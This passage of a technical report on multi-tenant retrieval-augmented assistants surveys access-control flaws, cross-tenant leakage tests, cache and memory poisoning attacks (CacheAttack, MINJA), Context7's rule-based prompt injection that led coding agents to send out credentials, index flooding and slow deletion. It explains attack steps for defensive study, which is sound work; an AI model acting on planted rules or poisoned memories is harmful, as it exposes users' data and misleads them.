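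In a third case, Open WebUI checked permissions too late. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3593* (2026), a user with read-only access could upload a file and name the target knowledge base in the upload's metadata. Open WebUI added the file to the knowledge base's list before checking for write access. The failed check kept the file out of the search index but left it on the list, so a routine rebuild of the index by the owner could later make the attacker's text searchable. Version 0.10.0 fixed the flaw.

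Open WebUI also had a flaw in how it deleted files. OSV's *GHSA-26gm-93rw-cchf* (2026) explains that the software checked whether the user could write to a knowledge base, but not whether the file belonged to that knowledge base. This resembles the ChromaDB request that names the bakery's tenant and the law firm's collection. Deleting a legitimate document can also help a poisoning attack, because a planted ticket no longer has to compete with it.

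### Filters that users can rewrite

A tenant filter can also fail if the user can change it. Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI to Java programs, turns filters into queries for different vector stores. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), published on 17 March, describes how signed-in users could bypass metadata filters, including those that separated tenants. The toolkit inserted user input into a query without properly marking where the input ended, so part of the input could act as part of the query. Unlike prompt injection, this database attack doesn't depend on how a language model responds.

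Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* demonstrates a similar flaw with five documents from three tenants. A normal request for a tenant called acme returned its two documents. Tenable then sent a request that closed the filter early and added "OR true", a condition every document meets, and the search returned all five. A similar request to the delete function deleted all five.

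These flaws can be exploited only if a program puts users' input into its filters. In Tenable's example, the web request supplied the names of the filter field and the tenant. A careful programmer would take the tenant from the user's login instead. But users may have good reason to filter by other things, such as a product name, and unsafe handling of that value could still let them change the whole query. Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), published on 27 April, lists versions 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 as fixed.

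Less than two weeks later, Spring's *CVE-2026-41705* (2026) described another injection flaw, in the function that deletes documents from Milvus, a vector database. An attacker could destroy data by inserting query text through a document's identifier. Versions 1.0.7 and 1.1.6 fixed it.

### Reading without poisoning, and joining the wrong tenant

Some access flaws leak documents without poisoning anyone's answers. Shani and Zaban (2026), in *DifyTap*, describe four flaws in Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Three of them affected multiple tenants on its cloud service. NVD's *CVE-2026-41949* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, covers a flaw in Dify's file preview that let any signed-in user with a file's UUID read up to 3,000 characters of it, whichever tenant it belonged to. Requiring an account gave little protection because anyone could register on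 Dify Cloud for free. The preview didn't put the attacker's text into another tenant's prompt.

An attacker who can join the victim's tenant may not need to get past any filter. NVD's *CVE-2025-25282 Detail* describes a flaw in RAGFlow, an open-source RAG system, that let a signed-in user list another tenant's accounts and add an account to that tenant. The new account could pass later checks as an ordinary member. If members can upload documents, the attacker could poison the corpus through the normal upload page, and the poisoned document's label would match the system's records.

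### The three-tenant experiment

Arceo and Narsing, both of Red Hat, presented an experiment at a conference in May 2026 on how well a read filter prevents leaks. They tested the filter in OGX, an open-source framework in which they had implemented their design. Three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal) each had 100 documents of about 512 tokens, with some overlap in subject. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers.

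The experiment compared four arrangements. The access gate, which limited each user to permitted documents, was on or off, and the orchestration program, which passes requests between the search and the model, ran on the user's side or on the server. Each arrangement received 300 questions that users were allowed to ask, 300 attempts to get another tenant's documents, and 90 prompt injection attempts.

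Without the gate, 98% to 100% of the ordinary attempts returned at least one chunk from another tenant. Of the injection attempts, 72 of 90 leaked with user-side orchestration and 56 of 90 with server-side orchestration. The gate reduced all of these figures to zero. It worked whatever the prompt contained because it kept the forbidden documents from reaching the model.

The gate worked equally well on the client and the server in these tests, but a user who controls the client could skip it. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend enforcing it on the server. The gate added about 19 milliseconds to a search, while server-side orchestration added about three seconds to the total response time.

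The near-total leakage without a gate comes from users who asked for another tenant's documents, so it doesn't show how often an innocent question would return another tenant's text. A separate test with artificial embeddings is more relevant to the help assistant, whose clients all ask about the same product. In that test, the tenants' embeddings had a similarity of about 0.95, and 52% of searches without a gate returned another tenant's text. Filtering raised the share of relevant results in the top five from 20% to 43%. But when the software filtered only after searching, it missed more of the relevant documents as the index grew, so tenants can affect each other even when nothing leaks.

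Arceo and Narsing's experiment measured only leakage. They planted no false documents and didn't count wrong answers. Their guarantee assumes that the system assigns each document's owner correctly during ingestion and that nobody can change it afterwards. If someone at the bakery used a missing write check to put a false ticket in the law firm's collection, the gate would return it to the law firm's staff as a permitted document, and the leakage rate would still be 0%.

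The operator can also use the harmless-sentence test for write paths to detect this failure, by trying to add the sentence to another tenant's collection and then searching for it as that tenant. The test should cover every interface, including old and internal ones. It should also include attempts to overwrite and delete a document, since the products with these flaws often protected one operation and left another open.

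## Can one tenant still affect another when the separation works?

Suppose the company that runs the help assistant has fixed every flaw of this kind. Each ticket carries the right label, no client can write to another's collection, and every search returns only what the person asking may read. The bakery can still affect the law firm's answers because the two clients share more than an index. They read the same manuals, and the company may reuse saved answers or let the assistant learn from past conversations. Even when no text passes between two tenants, their chunks may compete for places in the same search.

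### Documentation that every customer receives

A tenant filter lets shared content through because everyone is supposed to see it. If one of the three administrators puts a wrong reset address in the manuals, that address reaches all the clients. If the firm also added a community page where clients post tips for each other, every client could write to the corpus that every other client searches, without any filter failing.

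Context7 shows how this can happen on a larger scale. It gives AI coding assistants current documentation for software libraries from one central registry. Its Custom Rules feature let a library's maintainers add guidance for the assistants. According to PointGuard AI, a security vendor, an attacker could register a library, put malicious instructions in its rules, and wait for a developer's assistant to look it up. Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that assistants received the rules exactly as submitted, and that the Context7 server had more than 8 million downloads.

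NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail* lists Context7 versions up to 2.1.2 as affected. After a routine request for documentation, the planted rules could make a coding agent send the developer's credentials to the attacker and delete files. VulnCheck's *context7 prompt injection via custom ai instructions* credits the discovery to Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security and rates the flaw 6.4 out of 10. Within that score, the impact is rated as none for Context7 itself and high for connected systems. The attacker needed only an ordinary contributor's privileges.

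The download figure overstates how many people one attacker could reach, because the attack only worked on developers who asked about the poisoned library. Few developers would ask about an invented library with no users, but a popular library's maintainer, or someone with that maintainer's password, could reach many more.

Filtering out instructions wouldn't close this route, because documentation is full of statements developers act on. LAP Blog's *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great* describes a test on Context Hub, another registry of community-contributed documents, in which a poisoned document could add an unwanted software package to a developer's project without notice. This is one blog's test of an early version, but documentation normally names packages to install, so a filter would have little to detect.

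### Answers saved for the next person who asks

Many people ask an assistant the same thing, and generating a new answer each time costs money. A semantic cache stores each question with its answer. When a new question q arrives, the cache compares its embedding with that of each stored question c, and returns the stored answer if

cos(E(q), E(c)) ≥ τ

Here E is the embedding model and τ is a threshold that the operator sets. On a match, the system skips both the search and the language model, so the tenant filter on documents never runs and no legitimate chunk is retrieved that could contradict the false answer. A cache shared between clients should hold only answers based on documents that all of them may read, but this rule doesn't prevent poisoning, because an attacker can supply the false text in a question.

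Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an attack called CacheAttack. The attacker can't edit the cache and only sends prompts, which have two parts:

attacker's prompt = malicious request ⊕ suffix

A program searches for a suffix that, when added to a malicious request, moves the whole prompt's embedding close to that of a question the victim is expected to ask. The model answers the malicious request, and the cache stores the answer. When the victim asks the expected question, the cache finds a match and returns the attacker's answer. PoisonedRAG's texts have a similar two-part design.

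The attacker also needs to know whether a planted prompt matches, and can tell from response times because cached answers arrive faster than new ones. One version of the attack tests every candidate on the real service and has to wait for old entries to expire between attempts. The other tests candidates on a local copy of the cache with a public embedding model, then checks only the best ones on the real service.

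The tests used 50 questions from Natural Questions and a set of 4,185 malicious prompts. On GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, the two versions of the attack matched 87% and 83% of the victims' questions, and the victim received the malicious content in 81% and 77% of cases. Match rates on Amazon's and Microsoft's caching services ranged from 78% to 88%. In a demonstration with a financial agent, a victim asked about market news and the agent reused a planted response that contained an order to sell 5,000 shares.

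These rates probably overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because the program built each suffix for the exact question the victim then sent, and real users would word it in their own way. The attacker may also guess the wrong embedding model. When the researchers built suffixes for one model and tested them on another, the match rate ranged from 50% to 87%, compared with 92% to 94% when the model was the same.

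Giving each user a separate cache stops the attack between users, but fewer questions then match a cached one, so the service pays to generate more answers. As a compromise, the help assistant could keep one cache per client. The law firm's staff would still share cached answers with each other, and the bakery's staff could poison only the bakery's cache.

Other defences keep the shared cache and check each match. *LaCache*, by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), has a small model write the first 20 or so tokens of a fresh answer and compares them with the start of the stored one. In their tests, this reduced malicious matches to nearly zero and kept over 90% of the legitimate ones. Their proof assumes that the malicious answer differs substantially in meaning from the true one. An answer that changes only a reset address may not meet that condition, since both answers could begin "To reset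 your password, write to".

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out this weakness in *Similarity Is Not Validity* and examine the stored question instead. Their method deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether the rest matches the new question more closely. Deleting part of an ordinary rewording usually makes the match worse, while deleting the attacker's addition from a poisoned entry makes it better. The method also checks whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer, to avoid rejecting harmless additions such as "please answer briefly". It blocked 82% to 98% of poisoned entries while rejecting 5% of valid matches, and took at most 0.11 milliseconds per match.

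This check assumes that the model answers a plain version of the question correctly. If a poisoned ticket has already caused the model to give the wrong address, an employee's ordinary question can put that address into the cache. The question will contain no suspicious addition for the check to delete.

### Memory shared between users

An agent's memory stores records of earlier tasks, which the agent retrieves as examples when a similar task comes up. Sharing these records between users can improve the agent's performance. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called ShareMem with four language models. On a web navigation test, access to other users' records raised the share of correct steps by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points over using only the user's own.

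Even honest records from other users can do harm. ShareMem shares procedures between users but keeps each user's preferences private. Hu and colleagues compared it with a version that also retrieved other users' preferences, labeled as coming from someone else and not binding. Adding those preferences lowered the Gemma model's score on a coding test from 57.6 to 50.1. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem unintentional cross-user contamination.

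An attacker can add harmful records by asking questions. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called MINJA and tested it on agents including a medical one. The attacker asks about patient A and adds that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent accepts this, looks up patient B, and saves the question and its reasoning. The attacker then repeats the request, shortening the false explanation each time, and the agent keeps copying the reasoning from its earlier records. Eventually the memory holds an ordinary question about patient A with steps that look up patient B. When a doctor asks about patient A, the agent retrieves that record as an example and may fetch patient B's data instead.

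Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and the attack then redirected 76.8% of the victims' questions. The redirection rate was 57% for swapping patients, 90% for swapping medications, and 99% for swapping products in an online shop with GPT-4o.

The memories in these tests were nearly empty at the start, and the other users' questions had nothing to do with the victim. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap with six legitimate records already stored, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 7% with GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to zero with Llama 3.1 8B. The agent retrieved only three records at a time, so legitimate records could crowd out the false ones. The test covered one pair of patients, and the attacker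 sent two malicious questions instead of MINJA's 15, so it doesn't show that a well-used memory is safe. The result is consistent with the finding that poisoned documents have less effect when legitimate documents answer the same question.

These experiments involved users of a single agent, such as the doctors and nurses of one hospital. If the help assistant saved each client's solved problems as examples for the others, the bakery's staff could redirect the law firm's answers in the same way without touching the law firm's tickets.

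### Crowding out another tenant's evidence

Tenants can also affect each other through the way search works, even when neither receives the other's text. *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017) was an early description of this problem. Keyword search commonly gives rare words more weight, and if the system measures rarity across all tenants' documents, one tenant's private text can change the scores another tenant sees.

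In a vector index, the danger comes from the order in which the system searches and filters. Under post-filtering, the search first fetches more candidates than it needs, then discards those that the user may not see. If the model needs k chunks and the search fetches αk, a foreign share f leaves αk(1 − f) usable chunks. This is less than k when

f > 1 − 1/α

*Bounded Provisional Visibility* gives this condition for items that a system itself has hidden, and the same arithmetic applies to other tenants' items. With k = 10 and α = 4, the search fetches 40 candidates, and the limit is 75%, or 30 chunks from other tenants.

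| Foreign chunks among the 40 nearest | Usable chunks | Chunks the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 31 | 9 | 9 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 |

Someone at the bakery could file 40 tickets that each begin with "How do I reset my password?" If an employee of the law firm then asked that question, the tickets would rank above nearly everything else, and the filter would correctly discard all 40. The employee would get an answer based on none of the law firm's documents. This example comes from a calculation, not a reported attack.

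The flood removes the lowest-ranked chunks first, which could help a second attack. Suppose the attacker also emails the law firm's support address a false ticket that repeats the question. With 36 foreign chunks taking places in the search results, the false ticket would be one of four chunks in the prompt instead of one of ten. In PoisonedRAG's experiments, the model gave the false answer more often as the poisoned share of the prompt grew.

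A service with many similar clients would run into trouble even without an attacker. If 50 clients have equal numbers of tickets about the same product, an average of 98% of the candidates for a common question belong to other clients. Of 40 candidates, an average of only 0.8 would belong to the client asking. An operator would soon notice this and fetch more candidates. An attacker's flood is harder to notice when it affects only one subject, because searches on other subjects still work normally.

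Raising α makes a flood harder, but every search then has to examine more candidates. To leave the model with fewer than k permitted chunks, the attacker needs (α − 1)k + 1 foreign ones. When k is 10, that is 31 chunks if α is 4 and 491 if α is 50. A system could also keep fetching until it has found k permitted chunks, in which case a flood would slow the law firm's searches instead of emptying their results.

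### Changing the index

Pre-filtering applies the permission check during the search, so other tenants' chunks don't take up any of the k places in the results. A permission change can take effect at once with post-filtering, but with pre-filtering the delay depends on how quickly the database makes updates visible to searches. With pre-filtering, an HNSW search may also fail to reach permitted chunks if most of their neighbours are forbidden. Some indexes reduce this risk by giving each chunk more links.

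Another approach divides the index so that a search meets fewer forbidden chunks. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) starts with the roles that companies already use to manage permissions, such as "manager" or "HR". A separate index for each role needs no filter, but in the paper's experiments the duplicated documents took 27 times as much storage as a single index. HoneyBee instead builds overlapping partitions and copies documents only where this speeds up searches enough to justify the space. The operator sets a storage limit and a minimum average recall, and the software looks for the fastest arrangement that meets both.

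*Don't Stir the Pot!* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) divides the data more finely, into blocks of chunks that exactly the same set of roles may read. Its method, VEDA, then copies or merges blocks within a storage budget. Merging saves space but lets some forbidden chunks into a role's searches, which copying avoids by using more space. A search starts with the indexes that contain only permitted chunks, and searches further into a mixed index only if that could improve the results.

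| Design | Storage | Speed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index, filtered after the search | 1× | Slows down when the search has to fetch more | Falls for users who may see little, unless the search fetches more |
| One index per role | 27× in HoneyBee's experiments | Fast, with no filtering | No loss from filtering |
| HoneyBee | 1.4× | Up to 6 times as fast as one filtered index | Operator sets a minimum average |
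| VEDA | Operator sets a budget | 9 to 43 times as fast as HoneyBee | High in the speed comparisons |

VEDA's advantage can't be multiplied by HoneyBee's because the figures come from different experiments. VEDA's range is for searches by users with a single role. Han and colleagues found that one index with a filter is more efficient for users who are allowed to read most of the data.

They also give a formula for how much further a search must reach in a mixed index:

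λ = chunks in the index ÷ chunks in it that the user may read, rounded up

If the law firm may read 2,000 of 10,000 chunks, λ is 5, and the search fetches 50 candidates to find 10. This correction works when foreign chunks are spread evenly, but a flood concentrates on one subject. If the bakery adds 51 tickets about password resets, λ rises only to 6, and the search fetches 60 candidates. If the 51 new tickets rank first, they leave nine of the 60 places, as 31 did in the earlier example. Dividing the index protects the law firm from this only if the firm's searches avoid partitions that contain the bakery's tickets.

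For separate companies, that protection adds much less overhead than the 27-fold figure suggests, because clients' tickets don't overlap the way colleagues' permissions do. Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every chunk is faster for small groups, so small clients don't need an HNSW graph. Flooding the shared collection of manuals would still crowd out correct instructions for every client, but only people who can write to that collection could do this.

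## How long can a deleted document still shape answers?

A support agent finds the wiki page with the wrong reset address and deletes it. Anyone who follows a link to the page now gets an error, so the agent considers the problem solved. The assistant may still give out the address for hours or days, because "deleting" a document can mean four different events:

- Removal at the source: the wiki no longer shows the page.
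- Removal from the index: searches no longer return the page's chunks.
- Removal from caches and copies: no saved answer or second index still contains the text.
- Erasure from storage: nobody can recover the text or its embeddings from a disk or a backup.

The agent has only removed the document at the source. The wrong answers stop once the text is also gone from the index, the caches and the copies. Erasing the text from storage matters mainly for secrecy.

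### Following one deleted page

Microsoft's connector for Confluence, a wiki product, is a good model for the help assistant's wiki connector. According to Microsoft, it has the usual default schedule of an incremental crawl every 15 minutes and a full crawl every day, and only the full crawl detects deletions. Suppose the firm starts its full crawl at 1 a.m., caches answers for 24 hours, and keeps each nightly backup for 30 days.

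| Time | Event | Can the assistant still give the wrong address? |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:05 | An employee publishes the page | Not yet |
| Monday 09:15 | An incremental crawl copies the page into the index | Yes |
| Monday 10:00 | The support agent deletes the page from the wiki | Yes, from the index |
| Tuesday 00:50 | Someone on the night shift asks about passwords, and the cache saves the answer | Yes, from the index and the cache |
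| Tuesday 01:20 | The full crawl finishes and removes the page's chunks | Yes, from the cache |
| Wednesday 00:50 | The saved answer expires | No |
| About a month later | The last backup containing the page expires | No |

The page was on the wiki for 55 minutes, but it could affect answers for more than 39 hours.

If people delete pages at random moments, the average wait for the next full crawl is half the interval between crawls. That is 12 hours for a daily crawl and two weeks for a crawl every four weeks, the longest interval in Microsoft's older guide. The cache adds to this, since it can save a wrong answer just before the chunk leaves the index. The longest possible exposure after a deletion is therefore

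F + r + C

where F is the interval between full crawls, r is the time a crawl takes, and C is how long the cache keeps an answer. For this firm it comes to 48 hours and 20 minutes. With 100 questions a month about passwords and payments, about seven people would ask one in that time.

The agent should also clean up in the right order, removing the page from the wiki first, then from the index, and clearing the cache last. If the agent clears the cache first, at 10:00 on Monday, the next person to ask about passwords will make the assistant retrieve the page again, and the cache will save the wrong answer again. If the agent removes the chunks from the index by hand while the page is still on the wiki, the page would be back the next morning. Microsoft's *Copilot connectors SDK best practices* explains that a full crawl adds any item that is missing from the index. These steps don't remove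 a poisoned answer that somebody has saved as a new document.

With this connector, the agent could have fixed the index faster by correcting the address on the page before deleting it. An incremental crawl picks up edits, so the right address would have reached the index within about 15 minutes. The wiki's page history would have kept the false version as evidence.

An attacker can use the same difference in timing by publishing a false page just before an incremental crawl and deleting it a few minutes later. Colleagues then have almost nothing to notice on the wiki, but the assistant can draw on the page until that night.

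### When somebody withdraws a permission

Suppose the security team's notes on administrator passwords are open to all 200 employees by mistake, and an administrator restricts them at 10:00 on Monday. The notes should stay in the index, but the copied ACL is out of date and still lists everyone as a reader.

According to Microsoft's guide to the Confluence connector, permission changes are picked up only by the full crawl. From 10:00, the wiki would refuse to show an employee the notes, but the assistant could quote them until 01:20 on Tuesday. The Microsoft 365 Roadmap marks more frequent permission updates as launched, which should shorten this delay, though the entry gives no interval. According to the guide, changes to users and groups are also picked up only by the full crawl, so an employee who leaves the security team on Monday morning might keep their access through the assistant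 for the rest of the day.

If an administrator chose the connector's "Everyone" setting, the new restriction never takes effect, even after the next crawl. A shared cache can also keep returning an answer drawn from the notes after that crawl.

Amazon Q Business, Amazon's workplace assistant, also ties permission changes to its synchronisation schedule. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the connectors update ACLs each time they crawl a source, and advises customers to synchronise regularly. AWS's *DeleteDocument* carries a notice that the product closed to new customers on 31 July 2026, but existing customers still depend on that schedule.

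Removing someone's write permission has even less effect. It stops them from adding new false pages, but the pages they have already added stay in the index unless the operator can revoke everything from that source.

### What researchers measured in Copilot in 2024

RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long Copilot kept using material after they deleted it from SharePoint. They deleted either a whole document or only the relevant text in it, then repeated a question until the answer changed.

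| Material removed | Whole document deleted | Text edited out, document kept |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 42 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Benign | 164 seconds | 183 seconds |

The repeated measurements were close together, with margins of two to five seconds. The researchers don't explain why benign material lasted so much longer. Copilot could also write a new document from malicious text for 39 seconds after they edited it out, and from benign text for 143 seconds. It could not do this with material from a deleted document.

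A deleted document can serve an attacker better than a live one. In RoyChowdhury and colleagues' example, the saleswoman deletes her fake sales report before the director asks Copilot about sales. Copilot gives the false figures with what looks like an ordinary citation, but the link leads to a "404 Not Found" page, so the director can't check the report or compare it with the genuine one. The researchers conclude that the director can't find out who the attacker was. That seems too strong, since the dead link in their example still includes the saleswoman's name, and an administrator may be able to recover the file or look up who deleted it.

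An attacker can do little with a 42-second window without knowing when the victim will ask. If the connector waits for a nightly crawl, the attacker has most of a working day.

The 2024 figures are dated and apply only to files in SharePoint, which Copilot indexes without a separate connector. Microsoft says that new documents on shared sites enter that index daily and that updates to indexed documents take effect immediately, but it gives no time for deletions. In the 2024 test, deleting the whole document worked faster than editing it, whereas with the Confluence connector an edit should work much faster than a deletion. An operator can find out which is faster by indexing two documents that each contain a harmless sentence, deleting one document, editing the sentence out of the other, and asking about both sentences until they disappear from the answers.

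The paper also describes an attack on confidentiality. An owner shares a secret file by mistake and withdraws access before anybody opens it. The owner would normally conclude that nothing had leaked, but Copilot may have indexed the file in the meantime and could still reveal it. The measurements for this attack, 164 and 183 seconds in the table, come from deleting benign documents and text. The paper doesn't report how long a withdrawn permission takes to reach Copilot.

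### When the synchronisation goes wrong

The timeline for the wiki page was based on the full crawl running on time. According to Microsoft's older guide, a crawl can start up to an hour late, and a full crawl has to wait if an incremental one is still running. A firm that builds its own connector can avoid the overnight wait, because custom connectors can report deletions during incremental crawls.

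Microsoft also plans faster updates for connectors including Confluence and Jira. These would use webhooks, which are messages that a source sends as soon as something changes. Microsoft's *Improved content freshness using Copilot connectors with webhooks-led notifications* (2025) lists general availability for October 2026, and the feature was still in development in July 2026. The entry describes more frequent updates but doesn't mention deletions.

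Some systems don't check for deletions unless the operator sets them up to do so. In Azure AI Search, a Microsoft service for building search systems, a program called an indexer reads files from storage and adds them to an index. Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, a guide from the Chinese edition of its documentation, explains that the indexer detects changed files automatically but not deleted ones. The operator has to set up a deletion policy before the indexer first runs. A file deleted before the policy is in place stays in the index, even if the operator adds the policy later and resets the indexer. Microsoft suggests creating a new index in that case.

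With the policy in place, the safe procedure is to mark the file as deleted, let the indexer remove its entry, and only then delete the file itself. If the file disappears first, its entry stays in the index until somebody removes it by hand. A support agent who deletes a bad file right away, as most people would, can therefore leave its text in the index indefinitely.

Customers have reported that deleted text can stay in an index even after someone has tried to synchronise it. On a Microsoft forum, lakshmi (2024), in *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data*, described an assistant that kept answering from a deleted document after a reset and another run of the indexer. Greentree, in *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, described a system with two indexers, one that cut documents into chunks and one that indexed the chunks. When someone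 deleted a file, its text disappeared from the first index but stayed in the final one. Two forum posts can't show how common such failures are.

An operator who removes an orphan by hand can fail without noticing. Each chunk can have its own long identifier, and according to Microsoft, a request to delete an identifier that doesn't exist still returns a success code. An operator who mistypes one character therefore sees the same confirmation as if the deletion had worked. Looking up the mistyped identifier afterwards won't reveal the mistake, because nothing is stored under it. Searching for the false sentence is a better check.

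A restored file may also stay missing from the index. Suppose an attacker deletes the genuine page about password resets and an administrator restores it from Azure's storage. The restored file keeps its old modification date, so the indexer may skip it. Without the correct instructions in the index, a false ticket on the same subject is more likely to be retrieved. Microsoft recommends saving the file's metadata again, which updates the date.

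An optional safety setting in Amazon Bedrock, a platform for building AI applications, can block a large clean-up. AWS's *DeletionProtectionConfiguration* describes the setting, which caps the percentage of documents that one synchronisation may delete. The operator chooses the cap. If a synchronisation would exceed it, the software skips all the deletions and leaves the documents in the index. This is presumably meant for accidents, such as a source that looks empty because of a fault. But suppose an attacker's script has added 1,200 false pages to a corpus that now holds 10,000, and the cap is 10%. Deleting all 1,200 from the source would exceed the cap, so they would all stay searchable, along with any other page that somebody deleted the same day.

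A synchronisation can also fail partway through. AWS's *Troubleshooting data source connectors* explains that a run in Amazon Q Business can end as "Succeeded", "Incomplete" or "Failed", and that the console shows how many documents the run deleted. If an agent deleted a page yesterday and the count is zero this morning, the page is probably still in the index.

### How quickly does the database delete a record?

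All these delays arise before the database receives a deletion request. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested what happens afterwards. They deleted 18 records from each of five vector databases and search tools, including ChromaDB, Pinecone, Weaviate and Milvus, and ran the test three times, for a total of 270 trials. Before each deletion, they found a query that ranked the record first. Afterwards, they reran the query and checked the first 40 results. The deleted record didn't appear in any of the trials.

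The researchers waited at least two seconds before searching Weaviate and Milvus again and at least five for Pinecone, so deletion was quick but not necessarily instant. The main collection also held only 500 invented patient records, and every request specified the right record. Even so, if the help assistant still retrieves a wiki page hours after someone deleted it, the connector is much more likely to be the cause than the database. Either the connector hasn't sent the database a request to delete the page's chunks, or the request has failed.

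### What stays on the disk

A record that no longer appears in searches may still be in the database's files. Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia passages into ChromaDB, deleted 500 of them in the normal way, and then read the index file directly. All 500 embeddings were still there, almost unchanged. ChromaDB had marked the records as deleted in a separate table without changing the index file, which is called soft deletion.

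The evidence about the other two systems is weaker. The study used a FAISS index with no delete function, so it's no surprise that the embeddings remained. The researchers couldn't extract embeddings from Weaviate's files, but inferred that the data was still there because the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion.

Software can turn an embedding partly back into text. The researchers used Vec2Text, which guesses a passage, computes its embedding and revises the guess to bring that embedding closer to the target. From 98 deleted biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5% of the names and 46.4% of the places. Some of these might have been lucky guesses or matches with records that were still live, so the researchers also tried 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the collection. Vec2Text recovered at least one name or place from nine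 of these records.

The recovery method did much worse on unfamiliar material. With real hospital notes, it recovered almost nothing until the researchers retrained it on medical text. With OpenAI's embeddings, the overlap between the recovered and original text was 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.21 in the main Wikipedia test. That drop suggests that knowing which embedding model the victim used matters a great deal, although Chakraborttii and colleagues argue that an attacker doesn't need to know.

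The attacker also needs access to the raw files, for example through a stolen backup or a job at the hosting company. Someone who can only ask the assistant questions can't reach them. The leftover embeddings could expose the contents of deleted documents, but they don't put false text into anyone's answer. Everyone in the firm could read the page with the wrong reset address anyway, and its embeddings might help an investigator work out what it contained.

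Restoring a backup can bring a deleted document back into answers. Suppose the help assistant's server fails on Thursday and the operator restores the index from Monday night's backup. The page with the wrong address becomes searchable again. A connector that compares the whole index with the wiki would remove the page in the next full crawl, but one that relies on a mark on the deleted file may never remove it if the file is gone.

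Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting deleted embeddings and destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text recovered nothing from the encrypted versions. Leaving the encrypted embeddings in the index lowered recall from 100% to 90.4%, so an operator would still have to remove them periodically. Encryption also can't protect earlier copies, including ordinary backups.

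### Can a deleted record still steer the search?

Mukkuzhi and colleagues also claim that a deleted record keeps influencing searches that no longer return it. This is plausible because adding a record to an HNSW graph changes some of the links around it. If the database doesn't repair those links after a deletion, later searches may follow a different path than if the record had never existed.

To measure this, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the top five results before and after deleting a target record, and called the distance between the two averages drift. The median drift was 0.1522 after deleting the target and 0.0412 after deleting a comparison record, which covered a similar subject but was not among the top five. Deleting the target caused more drift in 53 of 54 pairs.

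But the results would have shifted even in an index that compared the question with every record and had no links at all. Suppose the top five are the target x and four others, n₁ to n₄. After the deletion, the sixth-ranked record, n₅, moves up. The four others appear in both averages and cancel out, which leaves

drift = |x − n₅| ÷ 5

A drift of 0.1522 means that x and n₅ are 0.761 apart. For embeddings of length 1, that is a cosine similarity of 1 − 0.761²/2, or 0.71, which is unremarkable for two patient records on a similar subject. The drift formula also fits the paper's worked example, in which (0.9, 0.2) leaves a set of three results and (0.5, 0.6) enters. It gives the example's drift of about 0.19 from these coordinates alone.

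The comparison was also unequal because the target always ranked in the top five. In an exact search, deleting a top-five record is expected to cause some drift, while deleting a lower-ranked record causes none. The two records' ranks alone could therefore explain the 53 out of 54 result.

When the researchers rebuilt the index from scratch without the deleted records, the drift stayed at 0.1522. They interpret this as a failure to remove the deleted records' lingering influence. But the new index contains no links left over from the old one, so the drift should have fallen if old links had caused it.

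The proposed repair restores the links that existed before the record was added, and it reduced the drift to 0.0012. This is odd, because a drift near zero would mean that the top five results were almost the same as when they included the deleted record, and removing a record from the results should change them.

Deleting the comparison record caused a drift of 0.0412, even though the record hadn't been in the results. In an exact search, the deletion should have caused no drift. Repeating the search without deleting anything caused none, so ordinary variation between searches isn't the reason. The approximate search may have taken a different path after the deletion, which would be a small effect, but this hasn't been confirmed.

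*Ghost Vectors* has a comparison that looks more suitable, between an index that still contained 50 deleted records out of 1,000 and one without them. Chakraborttii and colleagues report that 95% of the neighbours in the results differed. Old links seem unlikely to have caused this, because each search compared the question with about 670 of the 1,000 embeddings and so should have found nearly all the true nearest neighbours in either index. The cause may have been the numbering. This kind of FAISS index identifies records by their position, so leaving out 50 gives most of the others new numbers. Unless the researchers corrected for that, the comparison would have counted the same record as two different ones.

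A better test would be to build two indexes from the same documents, but add the target to only one and then delete it. HNSW assigns records to layers partly at random, so researchers would also need to measure how much two indexes differ when neither ever held the target, and count only differences beyond that as lingering influence.

Even if such a test found an effect, the problem would differ from a stale index. Old links could change which surviving chunks the model receives, and might occasionally cause the search to miss the manual's page on password resets, but they couldn't put the deleted page's wrong address back into the prompt.

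## Can inspecting the documents keep poison out?

Removing a false document from the index, the caches and every copy can take days, so an operator would rather reject it during ingestion. Screening at that stage catches crude poison well but does much worse against a few plainly written documents that all make the same false claim about one subject.

### Scanning the text

A scan for hidden instructions looks for text addressed to the model, so it misses plain false statements. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) designed their checks for false statements of this kind.

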